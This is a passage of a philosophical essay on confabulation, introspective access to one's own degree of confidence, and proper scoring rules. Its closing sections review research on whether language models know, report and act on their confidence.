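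It also helped that participants knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose, and that the researchers listed the features for them. The referee could probably say with some accuracy whether she cared more about a paper's sample size or its methods. The study is much weaker evidence that she could tell whether resentment influenced her, because nobody would list resentment among the features.

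People don't always do this well, even with a list. In a student thesis on food choices, Farber (2026) found that only 12.9% of 471 participants gave their highest rankings to the same features their choices revealed. But each person made only 27 choices, which gives a much rougher estimate of what mattered to them than 100 would.

People are often wrong about their reasons in particular settings, especially when they would never suspect the influence or when someone has tampered with the record of what they chose. These findings don't give a general error rate, because Nisbett and Wilson deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong. The studies of homes and films are evidence against the claim that people have no access to their reasons at all.

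### Is a confabulator dishonest?

People confabulate when they give a false or ungrounded explanation of their own attitude or action without intending to deceive. Jefferson (2018), in *Confabulation, Rationalisation and Morality*, describes such explanations as sincerely believed. Confabulators are therefore not lying, but they can still be at fault, depending on why they confabulate.

If Nisbett and Wilson are right, she has made a mistake about causes. She is like a mechanic who blames a flat battery because that is usually why cars won't start. Nobody should blame a shopper for this, since it doesn't matter why she likes a pair of stockings. The referee is more at fault if she presents a guess as something she has observed. She could say "it was probably the statistics", and leaving out "probably" is careless or overconfident.

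Other confabulators seem to be defending themselves. Jefferson imagines walking past a beggar in icy rain without giving him anything, then watching a friend stop and give him money. The contrast is uncomfortable, so she tells herself that the beggar would only have spent it on drugs. She could offer this only as a justification, and admit that she walked past because she was cold and didn't want to dig out her wallet. Jefferson thinks most people avoid this admission because it makes doing the right thing look like an accident, so they present the justification as their motive.

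Like the referee who wants to think herself fair-minded, someone who habitually does this to look generous falls short of intellectual honesty. But if she offers the argument only as a justification, she makes no claim about her motive, and the right criticism is that the argument is bad.

In Jefferson's view, the moral harm of these explanations depends on the principle a person endorses, not on whether she is wrong about her motive. She discusses a case from the philosopher Summers in which someone gives a beggar money out of fear and then explains the gift by saying that it is good to help people in need. The explanation is false, but it puts some pressure on him to help the next beggar. Someone who tells himself that beggars only spend the money on drugs may become less generous, and one can blame him for that without calling him dishonest.

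The blog post *Authoring choices and constructing the self* suggests a further benefit. When a voter gives a reason for supporting a political candidate, even if that reason didn't originally move her, she can connect her support with her other opinions and revise it if the reason turns out to be bad. This is a good argument for giving reasons, but she could get the same benefit by saying "here is why I think he deserves support", without making any claim about what first won her over.

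Keeling thinks confabulators want to have met a rational obligation to know their reasons. She thinks this desire explains why people offer reasons rather than other kinds of cause. None of the participants she quotes from the moral survey said, for example, that their parents had drummed the view into them. She also thinks people invent reasons more readily for themselves than for others, though she acknowledges nobody has tested this directly.

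Keeling's indirect evidence includes a study by Emily Pronin and colleagues, in which people took a supposed test of social intelligence and learned whether they had scored well. Those who had done well rated the test more highly. After the experimenters described the tendency to judge tests in this self-protective way, people were more likely to see it in another participant's rating than in their own. In a later experiment, reading what the other participant had been thinking barely changed this. Keeling thinks this result counts against the view that people misjudge themselves only because they have extra, misleading evidence about their own thoughts.

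If she is right, confabulators fail to meet a rational obligation rather than a moral one, but they are still partly to blame if they ignored clear signs that they had no reason. A questioner who refuses to accept "I don't know" may also be partly responsible.

These accounts can be combined. Keeling allows that people may infer their reasons, and that their wish to have a reason may shape the inference. Jefferson thinks that explaining oneself and justifying oneself often coincide. So a false explanation alone doesn't settle how much blame a person deserves, and the person's response to correction is better evidence. Suppose the editor shows the referee that she has accepted equally small samples in papers whose conclusions she liked. If she made an innocent mistake about what caused her judgment, she should find this interesting and revise her explanation. If she dismisses the evidence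 without looking at it, she is no longer simply mistaken, and her wish to seem fair or reasonable is probably part of the reason.

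## Can someone report her confidence honestly without knowing it?

A shopper who explains her choice has to work out what caused it. The referee who writes "80% sure" has an easier job in one respect, because she only has to say how strong her belief is. But it isn't obvious what she should look at to judge its strength.

### Confidence as readiness to act

The referee might look for a feeling of conviction and judge how intense it is. The philosopher Frank Ramsey rejected this idea in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability" because people often feel practically nothing about the things they are surest of. You can cross your kitchen without feeling any conviction that the floor will hold. Ramsey proposed instead that the degree of a belief is roughly how far a person is prepared to act on it, and that bets can measure it. Suppose a ticket pays one pound if the paper is flawed. If the referee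 would pay at most 60 pence for it, her confidence is 0.6.

On this view, an observer may measure the referee's confidence better than she can. A colleague who offers her tickets at twenty different prices, and notes the price at which she stops buying, has good evidence of how sure she is. If she merely asks herself how sure she is, she is guessing without measuring. She could imagine being offered the tickets, but she would have to predict which ones she would buy, and she may get that wrong too.

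Bets are an imperfect measure of confidence, however. As Williamson (2020) points out in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, someone who refuses to bet for religious reasons may still be highly confident that gamblers go to hell. Dogramaci (2016), in *Knowing Our Degrees of Belief*, discusses the more general problem that choices depend on what people want as well as on how sure they are. If the referee refuses a ticket at 70 pence, she may doubt that the paper is flawed, or she may just hate losing money. Theorists have proved that if a person's choices are orderly enough, only one set of credences can explain them, but the proofs consider only credences that obey the laws of probability. Critics ask why anyone should assume that real people's credences do. The colleague therefore needs assumptions about the referee's mind that the bets alone can't confirm.

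Ramsey himself moved away from psychology in a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, where he reinterpreted these probabilities as a condition of consistency on the theory that people act to maximize what they can expect to gain. If these probabilities are no more than that, the referee may have no exact inner quantity to get right or wrong.

Dogramaci thinks Ramsey dismissed introspection too quickly. Even if people have no feeling that measures their confidence, an inner sense like the one Armstrong described might detect the strength of a belief directly, provided human brains include a scanner that can do this.

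### A score that rewards truthful reports

The editor could give referees a reason to report their confidence truthfully, even though he can't offer them bets on every paper. Suppose he eventually learns whether each paper was flawed. A referee who reported confidence r, between 0 and 1, that a paper was flawed then gets a penalty of (1 − r)² if it was flawed and r² if it was sound. This penalty is the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade predictions.

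If the referee's confidence is p, the penalty she should expect is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r².

Multiplying this out gives r² − 2pr + p, which is the same as (r − p)² + p(1 − p). Her report doesn't affect the second part. The first part is never negative and is zero only when r = p, so she expects the smallest penalty if she reports exactly how confident she is. If her confidence is 0.7, she expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.25 for reporting 0.9, and 0.30 for claiming to be certain.

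The squares are essential because without them the same referee would do best to exaggerate. If the penalty were 1 − r for a flawed paper and r for a sound one, she would expect to lose 0.42 by reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 by claiming certainty.

Suppose the editor explains all this and advises referees to report the number with the lowest expected penalty. To calculate that, a referee has to put a value for p into the formula, so she needs some access to her own confidence. If she puts in 0.8 when the bets she would accept put her at 0.6, she will report 0.8 and think she has followed the advice. The editor could avoid this problem by listing what she stands to lose under each possible report and letting her pick the one she likes best, as she would pick a bet. Her confidence would then guide her choice without her having to know what it was.

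Scores can also shape the reports of someone who has never thought about her confidence. A weather forecaster who learns every evening how large her penalty was may gradually improve. She needs no access to p to do this, but her reports may not express p, because the feedback only favors numbers that fit the weather. She might learn to say "60%" whenever the clouds look a certain way, even when she is sure it will rain and cancels her picnic. Her score would then improve while her reports moved further from what she thinks. Even if her reports happened to match her confidence, she would only be conforming to the rule "report your confidence", not following it, in Marcus and Schwenkler's sense.

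### Calibrated but unfaithful

A speaker answers 100 questions, 50 easy and 50 hard, and says she is "80% sure" each time. She gets all the easy ones right and 30 of the hard ones, for a total of 80, so she is perfectly calibrated. But suppose she would bet almost anything on her easy answers and only slightly better than even money on the hard ones. Then she understates her confidence in every easy answer and overstates it in every hard one, and she is calibrated only because these errors cancel out.

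The Brier score does show a difference here. Her average penalty is 0.16, and it would have been 0.12 if she had said "100%" for the easy questions and "60%" for the hard ones. Still, neither the score nor her calibration shows whether she reported her confidence faithfully. If the easy and hard questions had felt the same to her, and she would have bet on them all at the same odds, "80%" would have been a faithful report every time, even though she couldn't tell which questions were hard.

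People can also report their confidence faithfully without being well calibrated. A man who is 95% sure of his answers, says so, and is right 60% of the time is overconfident, but he isn't misrepresenting himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes the idea that people should treat themselves like measuring instruments and match their confidence to their expected reliability. If this man learns about his record, he has good reason to become less sure. If he still feels 95% sure, he can say, "I feel 95% sure, but I'm right about 60% of the time when I feel like this." This tells his listeners more than either number would alone. If he gave only "60%" as his own confidence, they would have a better forecast, but he would be misreporting how sure he is.

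Honesty requires a speaker to report the confidence she actually has, even if it is poorly calibrated, because honesty concerns how she sees things. Listeners often care more about calibration, and a speaker who cares about what they understand will want her reports to be both faithful and calibrated.

### How exactly can anyone know?

Close attention to herself may not be enough to make the referee faithful. Timothy Williamson argues in *Knowledge and Its Limits* that a person can't always tell what condition she is in by paying attention. He calls a condition luminous if a person in it is always in a position to know that she is, and he argues that only trivial conditions are luminous.

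The main example in *Are We Luminous?* (Srinivasan 2013) is a woman who wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon. All morning she concentrates on whether she feels cold, so whenever she is in a position to know that she does, she knows it. She warms up so gradually that she notices no difference from one millisecond to the next.

Suppose that feeling cold is luminous. At dawn she feels cold, so she knows that she does. Williamson argues that if she knows this at one moment, she must still feel cold a millisecond later. Otherwise her belief was too close to being false to count as knowledge. So she still feels cold a millisecond after dawn. Since feeling cold is luminous, she knows that too, which means she feels cold a millisecond after that. Repeating these steps implies that she feels cold at noon, when in fact she feels hot. Williamson rejects the assumption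 of luminosity and concludes that at some point in the morning she feels cold but is not in a position to know it.

In *Luminosity Regained*, Berker objects to the step from one millisecond to the next. Knowledge may well require that a person not hold the same belief falsely in very similar circumstances. But the woman might stop believing that she feels cold at the moment she stops feeling cold, and then she never believes it falsely. A constitutivist might explain this by saying that feeling cold and believing that one feels cold are partly the same condition. Berker complains that Williamson assumes there is no such connection.

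Williamson also states the argument in terms of degrees of confidence. In a passage that *Luminous Margins* quotes, he points out that a millisecond later the person is almost equally confident that he feels cold, on a similar basis. If he no longer feels cold by then, his confidence is misplaced, and his nearly identical confidence a moment earlier wasn't reliable enough for knowledge. Berker thinks a constitutive connection between feelings and degrees of confidence would block this version too. Srinivasan replies that the dispute depends largely on what kind of creatures people are. If their beliefs about their feelings could easily last slightly longer than the feelings do, that is enough for Williamson's argument, even if they ended together on this morning.

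The argument applies to anything that can change gradually enough, including confidence. Suppose the referee reads a long reply from the paper's author, and her confidence that the paper is flawed falls imperceptibly from 90% to 30%. At some point she is still more than 70% sure but can't know that she is. Srinivasan's picture of human beings seems especially plausible here, because it is hard to believe that anyone's opinion of how sure she is always exactly matches the bets she would accept.

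*Very Improbable Knowing* (Williamson 2013) describes what you can know by looking from a distance at an unmarked clock with a single hand. If the hand is pointing to 4:00, you might know only that it is between 3:55 and 4:05. The example concerns eyesight, but confidence may be similar. A referee who is 70% sure, and who can judge her confidence to within five percentage points, would know that it is between 65% and 75%.

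The referee may have little reason to think she knows even that her confidence is between 65% and 75%. In Williamson's model, you know that the clock hand is between 3:55 and 4:05 only if it points exactly to 4:00. If it pointed to 4:01, the most you could know would be that it was between 3:56 and 4:06. Likewise, the referee knows that her confidence is in that range only if it is exactly 70%. Even then, she can't rule out any of the eleven whole percentages in the range, so on her own evidence the probability that she knows this is only 1 in 11. If honesty allowed her to report only what she knew that she knew, she could say hardly anything about her confidence.

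So an editor can't reasonably demand that referees know their exact confidence. Dogramaci takes this for granted, remarking that outside a casino nobody can honestly report exact degrees of belief about most ordinary matters. The referee can write "about 70%", or rely on the editor to read "70%" that way. The editor loses very little, since rounding a real confidence of 73% to 70% adds just 0.0009 to the referee's expected Brier penalty.

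This doesn't excuse the referee who writes "80%" when she is 60% sure. Williamson's argument shows that self-knowledge has some margin of error, but not how wide it is, and twenty points is a lot to attribute to limited attention.

His argument also threatens Marcus's claim that everyone who believes something knows that she believes it. If a conviction fades slowly enough, there should be a moment when a person still has it and can honestly express it but doesn't know that she has it. Marcus would have to reply, as Berker does, that a belief can't outlast the person's knowledge that she has it.

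### Finding a number by thinking about the paper

In *Transparency and Partial Beliefs*, Tang considers whether transparency also works for confidence, so that the referee could find out how sure she is that the paper is flawed by asking how likely it is to be flawed. He insists that "likely" has to refer to something other than her own confidence, or she would only be asking the original question in different words.

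It could refer to objective chance. But suppose Ida knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails, but not which. She is 50% confident that it will land heads, although she knows that the chance is either 0 or 1. In another of Tang's cases, Jack has no idea whether some claim is true until Sue asserts it, and he knows that Sue is right 60% of the time. He becomes 60% confident, but he shouldn't conclude that the claim has a 60% chance of being true. For all he knows, 60% of the things Sue says are certain and the rest are impossible.

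"Likely" might instead describe how strongly the evidence supports the claim. This reading gives the right answers for Ida and Jack, but Tang argues that it fails elsewhere. Someone may have become 80% confident of something years ago because a fairly reliable person told her, and still be 70% confident after forgetting who said it. She now has no evidence to assess, yet she can know that she is fairly confident.

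Tang's best case is Callum, a trainee doctor who can't tell whether his patient's test results point to a benign tumor. A senior doctor looks at the same results and comments as she hurries off, but a loud noise keeps Callum from hearing whether she said a benign tumor was "very likely" or "very unlikely". He is now quite sure that the evidence either strongly supports a benign tumor or strongly counts against it. But he knows that he is still about 50% confident that the tumor is benign. So he can't have learned how confident he is by judging how strong the evidence is.

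One could reply that when Callum considers what the senior doctor might have said and treats the two possibilities as equally likely, he is still thinking about the tumor and the doctor rather than about himself. But Tang can ask what "equally likely" means. If it means that the evidence supports both equally, Callum may be as unsure about that as he was about the test results. If it means that he is equally confident of both, he is already describing himself.

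Dogramaci is more optimistic because he draws on a different theory of what "probably" means. According to credal expressivism, a person who says "Ed is probably late" expresses a degree of confidence that Ed is late, just as a person who says "Ed is late" expresses a belief. She is not describing her mind or stating an objective probability. If the referee concludes that the paper is probably flawed, she can infer that she is fairly confident that it is. She can learn more about her confidence from more complicated judgements, such as that one flaw is twice as likely as another.

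Tang also considers this theory and thinks it does not support the idea that people learn their confidence by looking outward, because a person who says "80% likely" would only be expressing her confidence. This is a fair criticism of a theory of self-knowledge, but expressing one's confidence may be enough for honesty. If credal expressivism is right, a referee can write "the paper is probably flawed" because that is how things seem to her, without first forming a view about how confident she is. A small child who says "maybe the dog is outside" can do the same.

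Confidence is harder to report as a number, because the referee has to choose 80 rather than 70. Parent (2025), in *Knowledge of One's Own Credences*, argues that when someone says "the probability is n" as a kind of reflex, it is a psychological law that she is expressing her own judgement. If she is also rational, her confidence will match the number, so hearing herself say it can give her reason to be certain how confident she is. This can't help a referee who enters 80 because it seems respectable. She may do so automatically, so Parent would need a way to distinguish her habit from a reflex that expresses a judgement.

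A referee may also be confused about percentages rather than about her own mind. Perhaps she uses "80%" to mean "I lean toward thinking so", much as Elvis used "sorry" to express shame. She would then be sincere on Ridge's account but would still mislead an editor who took the number literally. She could fix this by learning what the numbers imply about bets, without getting better at introspection.

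Her choice of words therefore affects what she has to know. She can honestly say "probably flawed" if her confidence guides what she says, but to say "I am 80% sure" she also needs some reason to think the figure is roughly right. A colleague's observations can supply that reason as well as introspection can. She doesn't face the Faithful Patient's problem, because she is reporting her confidence rather than trying to speak from a belief she has only heard about.

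### What experiments on confidence measure

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites 1997 work by the psychologist Asher Koriat, which indicates that when people seem to have insight into their own memories, they may be relying on shallow cues such as familiarity. For instance, someone might be sure that she will remember a name because it looks familiar, without having any access to the memory itself.

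This is evidence that people can't reliably inspect their own memories, but it doesn't show that they misreport their confidence. If a familiar name makes someone 90% sure that she will remember it, and she says "90%", her report is faithful. The familiarity has given her too much confidence, or confidence on poor grounds, but she hasn't misjudged how much she has. She would be wrong about herself only if she added that she was sure because she could tell the name was stored in her memory.

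Other researchers study metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. This differs from calibration. The speaker who said "80%" a hundred times was perfectly calibrated but had no sensitivity, because she was no surer when she was right than when she was wrong. Someone who says "99%" whenever she is right and "95%" whenever she is wrong is very poorly calibrated, even though her sensitivity is excellent.

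Sensitivity is easy to confuse with skill at the task. Suppose two people have to say which of two briefly flashed images contains more dots, and one of them has much better eyesight. Most of her correct answers will come from clear impressions and her few mistakes from faint ones, so her confidence will separate correct answers from mistakes well even if she has no special insight into her own performance. Singh and colleagues cite Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau (2012) and Stephen Fleming and Lau (2014) for measures that deal with this problem. Maniscalco and Lau's method estimates how skilled a person would have to be to produce her pattern of confidence if she made full use of the evidence behind her answers when judging her confidence. It then compares this estimate with her actual skill. By this measure, the person with better eyesight could be the worse judge of her own mistakes.

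Even good sensitivity doesn't show that people monitor their own minds. Singh and colleagues explain that a clear impression of the dots could produce both a correct answer and high confidence, without any further process that assesses the answer. Carruthers made a similar objection to experiments in which animals seemed to monitor their own uncertainty. To distinguish the two explanations, Fleming and Nathaniel Daw (2017) compared how well models of each kind account for people's behavior. Even without monitoring her own mind, a referee whose confidence rose and fell with the evidence in front of her could express it honestly. She would be attending to the paper, as transparency theorists recommend.

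All these measures compare a person's stated confidence with the accuracy of her answers, so they can't establish whether her stated confidence matches how sure she really is. To find that out, an experimenter needs a second measure of her confidence, such as the bets she is willing to accept.

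## Do language models know how confident they are?

Researchers can check a language model's stated confidence in more ways than they can check the referee's. They can record the probabilities it computes, ask it the same question many times, or examine its internal states, and compare the results with the confidence it states. But these measures can give different results, so anyone who claims that a model knows how confident it is has to specify which kind of confidence they mean.

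### Four ways to measure a model's confidence

When a model answers a multiple-choice question with options A to D, it computes a probability for each letter before writing one. If B gets 90%, researchers can treat 0.9 as the model's confidence in B, though they often have to adjust this figure first. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that the raw probabilities of OpenAI's GPT-4o were much too extreme. The researchers corrected this by dividing the scores behind the probabilities by 4.1, a number they chose using a separate set of questions. With only two options, this would turn 98% into about 72%. After the correction, the model's confidence differed from its accuracy by about five percentage points on average.

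Researchers can also ask the model the same question repeatedly and measure how often its answers agree. The answers can vary because models usually pick each piece of text at random according to its probability. When the answer is a single letter, this measure gives no information beyond the probabilities. But when the model writes freely, it may give the same answer every time even though each wording has a low probability, because it can word that answer in many ways.

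Researchers can also record a model's internal activations on thousands of questions, note which ones it answers correctly, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict this from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry information about whether the model will be right, but the model may not use that information when it states its confidence.

The last method is to ask the model how sure it is. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate whether they knew an answer before giving it. The estimates were informative but less well calibrated on new kinds of task. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) compared how decisively models worded their answers with how consistently they gave them. Models often sounded certain about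 answers they contradicted when asked again, so by this measure their wording did not faithfully reflect their uncertainty.

Kumaran and colleagues found that models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the corrected probabilities did. They also examined the models' activations just before the answer and concluded that the probabilities and the verbal reports each capture only part of a richer internal signal. If so, a model may have no single internal number for its reports to match. Ramsey's later view raised much the same possibility about people.

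### What models learn when they predict their own accuracy

Training can make a model's confidence much more informative, but it is less clear what the model has learned. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated this in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, using ten small open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). The models had to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. They answered without writing out any reasoning, so that the test would measure their knowledge rather than their reasoning. A model's accuracy on a question was the probability it gave to the correct option.

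The researchers attached a probe to each model and trained the two together to minimize the squared difference between predicted and actual accuracy. They tested the models on topics left out of training. For example, a model trained on questions about surgery and pharmacology was tested on ophthalmology and dermatology. Before training, the correlation between the confidence percentages that models stated in words and their accuracy was 0.04. After training, the correlation between the probe's predictions and accuracy was 0.73. Some of this improvement may come from using a probe instead of words.

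Yax and colleagues then compared the predictions with a property they call output consistency, which is how strongly a model favors one option over the rest, whether or not that option is correct. Their formula is 1 − H/log M, where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a standard measure of how spread out they are. Consistency is 0 if the model finds all the options equally likely and 1 if it always picks the same one. In these examples, the correct answer is A:

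| Probabilities of A, B, C and D | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1%, 97%, 1%, 1% | 0.01 | 0.88 |

A model that gives the probabilities in the bottom row is almost always wrong, but it is exactly as consistent as one that is almost always right.

On medical topics it hadn't trained on, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). The model was highly confident on many questions that it reliably got wrong. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate expected from random guessing, though its real accuracy was often lower. A system that relied on consistency would do the same, because it would predict about 25% when its probabilities were evenly spread across the answers. To predict anything lower, it would have to recognize that it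 was confidently wrong.

On arithmetic, the same model's confidence correlated 0.99 with its accuracy and 0.84 with its consistency. But the arithmetic test was closer to the training, since it involved multiplying by a one-digit number and the model had already trained on adding one-digit numbers and multiplying by larger ones. When models trained on arithmetic answered science or medicine questions, their confidence followed consistency again. Across more than 38,000 test questions, the less a question resembled the training questions, the more confidence tended to follow consistency instead of accuracy.

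Yax and colleagues compare the two signals to first-person and third-person knowledge. A model can estimate its consistency on any question from its current state. Predicting its accuracy directly is more like what an observer does after watching it answer hundreds of similar questions and seeing which ones it gets wrong. The models learned to track consistency early in training, and accuracy later and only for familiar kinds of question.

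The probe might have merely copied the answer probabilities, since it sat at the end of the network, where those probabilities form. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with the probe in the middle of the network. It still tracked consistency but largely stopped tracking accuracy separately. So information about how consistently the model will answer is present well before it finishes computing the answer.

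Confident errors can escape detection because models learn from texts that contain falsehoods, and a model may absorb a falsehood as firmly as a truth. Its internal state may then not show that the falsehood is a mistake. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) describes similar findings by Chi and colleagues, who reported that when a model gives a false answer because it has retrieved incorrect knowledge, its internal states are indistinguishable from those behind correct answers.

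Larger models that write out their reasoning may do better. For instance, they could correct an answer that conflicts with other information they have. But they would find the error by reasoning about the question, as the referee does when she rechecks the statistics, and not by examining their confidence.

### Being consistent and being right

Suppose a model would give the same answer to a question 97% of the time, and says it is "97% sure" of that answer. If "97% sure" describes the model's consistency, it is accurate even if the answer is false. A user who takes it to mean that the answer is 97% likely to be true is mistaking consistency for accuracy.

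One might reply that the model is still being honest, just as the overconfident man was when he said he was 95% sure. Yax and colleagues also cite a study by Baptiste Caziot and Pascal Mamassian (2021), which found that people's confidence in what they see follows their self-consistency more closely than their accuracy. If human confidence works that way, it seems unfair to demand more of a model.

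The comparison works only if the model's consistency is the same thing as its confidence, and it may not be. A student who picks B whenever she doesn't know the answer is consistent but not sure. Models can have similar habits. Kumaran and colleagues note that the order of the options affects the probabilities, so a high consistency score might come from a preference for the second option. To find out whether a model is sure of an answer in the sense that matters for honesty, researchers have to check that it relies on the answer elsewhere, for example by giving the same answer when the options are reordered or when a wrong answer would have serious consequences.

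Even when a model's consistency does reflect its confidence, the model could prevent the user's mistake the same way that man could, by mentioning its record on similar questions. To do this, it would need the third-person kind of knowledge, which it could get from its test results.

However, one speaker can't always have both kinds of knowledge. On familiar questions, the networks that Yax and colleagues trained could predict very low accuracy for answers that the original models gave almost every time. A person who learned that her answer was almost certainly wrong would stop believing it and could no longer honestly assert it. The trained networks avoid this conflict because training left them unable to answer questions, and they instead predict the original models' behavior.

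### Rewarding models for accurate confidence

Developers often train models to reason by rewarding them with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under this scheme, a model loses nothing by guessing or by sounding certain when it guesses. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a way to train models with proper scoring rules instead, the family of scores to which the Brier score belongs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the resulting reward. A model that states confidence q gets 1 − (1 − q)² if its answer is correct and −q² if it is wrong. If its chance of being right is p, its expected reward works out as

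p² − (q − p)².

As with the referee's penalty, the best report is q = p. Here it gives the model an expected score of p², so the model also scores higher by being right more often. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.36 when it reports 60% and 0.20 when it reports 100%.

A logarithmic penalty also favors accurate confidence, but it has no upper limit, so it can favor deliberately wrong answers. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, its expected reward is about −0.07 for giving its best answer and saying "60%", but it could get 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer and saying "0%". The Brier penalty removes this incentive because the expected reward for the best answer with accurate confidence is p², where p is the chance of being right, and p² is never below zero.

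Other researchers have built on the same idea. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a Brier score to the probabilities a model gives to every possible confidence statement from 0 to 100, which can shift its report on a wrong answer from 99% to 5%. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence a model expresses in its reasoning as well as in its answer. *SanSi* (2026) tests a Brier-type reward on a specialized decision model. Across three training runs, the average gap between the model's probabilities and its accuracy was 0.076, compared with 0.093 for ordinary supervised training, and accuracy was about the same.

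Like the weather forecaster's scores, all these rewards depend on what turns out to be true, so none of them directly rewards a model for reporting its own uncertainty. Yet experiments by Yax and colleagues, which also used a squared penalty, suggest that a model may learn some faithfulness. On unfamiliar questions, their models came to track a property of their own state. Training of this kind might therefore produce reports that are faithful on unfamiliar questions but merely well calibrated on familiar ones. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with models that state their confidence in words.

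### Do models act on the confidence they state?

Ramsey measured people's confidence in a belief by how far they would act on it, and Kumaran and colleagues tested GPT-4o in a similar way. They gave it 1,000 difficult factual questions with four options each, and it got 63.7% right. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, declining to answer, and advised the model to choose it if no other option was clearly correct. It declined 56.6% of the time. Its confidence in the first round, measured by corrected probabilities, predicted which questions it would decline. An extra ten percentage points of confidence made it about 12 points less likely to decline, and it was equally likely to answer or decline at about 77% confidence.

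The researchers also asked each model to say in words how confident it was in its first-round answer. In all four models they analyzed, these ratings helped predict when the model would decline, even after accounting for the probabilities. The ratings were worse than the probabilities at identifying correct answers, so they seem to have reflected something about the models' readiness to answer that had little to do with accuracy. This is good evidence of partial faithfulness, because each model gave the rating and made the decision on separate occasions.

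Kumaran and colleagues also tried to show that low confidence *causes* models to decline to answer. They computed the difference between the activations of Google's Gemma 3 27B on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added it to or subtracted it from the model's activations while it answered new questions. Gemma declined 66.5% of questions when they lowered its confidence as far as they could, and 7.0% when they raised it as far as they could. In their statistical analysis, changes in confidence accounted for about two-thirds of the effect.

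This result is less conclusive than it looks. The researchers defined high-confidence questions as those on which Gemma's best answer was much more probable than declining. Adding that difference may just have made declining less probable, regardless of any effect on the model's confidence in its answer. Their statistical analysis has the same problem, because its measure of confidence includes the probability of declining, which is very close to the behavior the measure is supposed to explain.

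In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine contracts to solve programming tasks. Before deciding whether to accept a contract, the model stated its chance of success. If it accepted, it earned a dollar for succeeding or lost a dollar for failing. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one. They tested both older models and newer ones such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

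Every model overestimated its chances of success, even after failing on half the tasks it had tried. But the models made roughly rational decisions given the chances they stated, with some aversion to risk. A model that is 90% sure of success expects to gain 80 cents from a contract, so accepting is rational given that estimate, even though the contract is worth nothing on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts and made a profit, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even.

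Barkan and colleagues take this match between words and decisions as evidence that models report their confidence reliably. It is weaker evidence than the separate ratings in the other study, because the models stated their confidence and made their decision together. A model that has just written "90%" may accept the contract because acceptance normally follows such a statement. The referee would also look consistent if she wrote "80%" because it seemed respectable and then felt obliged to bet accordingly.

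Another way to avoid this problem is not to ask for a report. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), models play a game in which they can answer a question themselves or delegate it. Frontier models from 2024 onward were increasingly able to use their own confidence to make this choice. In a follow-up, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, this ability varied with the kind of knowledge and with whether the questions were multiple-choice. A good result on one test therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will use its confidence well or report it faithfully elsewhere.

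Stated confidence may also fail to guide a model when it revises an answer, which is when users would most like it to. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports that when a model changed an answer, its stated confidence was barely better than chance at predicting whether the new answer was right.

### Estimating their own abilities

A model may have some sense of its confidence in a particular answer but still have a poor idea of how capable it is. Barkan and colleagues found that all the models they tested were overconfident on 1,140 short programming tasks, though most could tell to some extent which tasks they would solve. On longer, multi-step tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went along.

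The newest models may err in the opposite direction. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) describes quick, preliminary tests of frontier models. Without the hidden instructions that usually tell a model what it is, models knew whether they were Claude or ChatGPT, but not which version. Recent models also underestimated their abilities. Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, although Fable 5.2 is apparently one of the two models at the top of that index, judging by *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

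Variengien also let the models search the web and write code to test themselves, but the models barely changed their estimates. Most of the changes came when a model worked out how recent its training data was and inferred that it must be a newer model. Variengien suggests that models base their view of themselves more on texts about earlier AI systems than on their own performance.

These findings don't contradict those of Barkan and colleagues, who tested older models and asked about specific tasks. A programmer can underestimate her general ability and still be too sure that her latest program works. The findings also don't show that models fail at introspection, since a model has to learn its benchmark scores from outside evidence. A model that relies on outdated descriptions of AI may misjudge its scores because it lacks that evidence.

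### Could another system know as much?

A model's confidence can be informative even if the model has no privileged access to its own states. Many questions are obviously hard, and another system could guess that the model will get them wrong. Most of the results don't rule this out. Yax and colleagues didn't test whether another model could predict their models' consistency from the question alone. Kumaran and colleagues compared confidence with some features available to an outsider, including the question's difficulty and meaning, and found that confidence predicted whether a model would decline to answer about ten times as strongly. But comparing confidence with the predictions of a second language model that read the same question would be a much harder test.

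*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports a test of this kind on two large models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B. Each model learned to predict which questions it would get right and which the other would. When they could see the answers, Qwen predicted Llama's successes better than Llama did. In another version of the test, they predicted either model's successes about equally well. A model with private knowledge of its own confidence should have had an advantage when predicting itself, but neither model had one.

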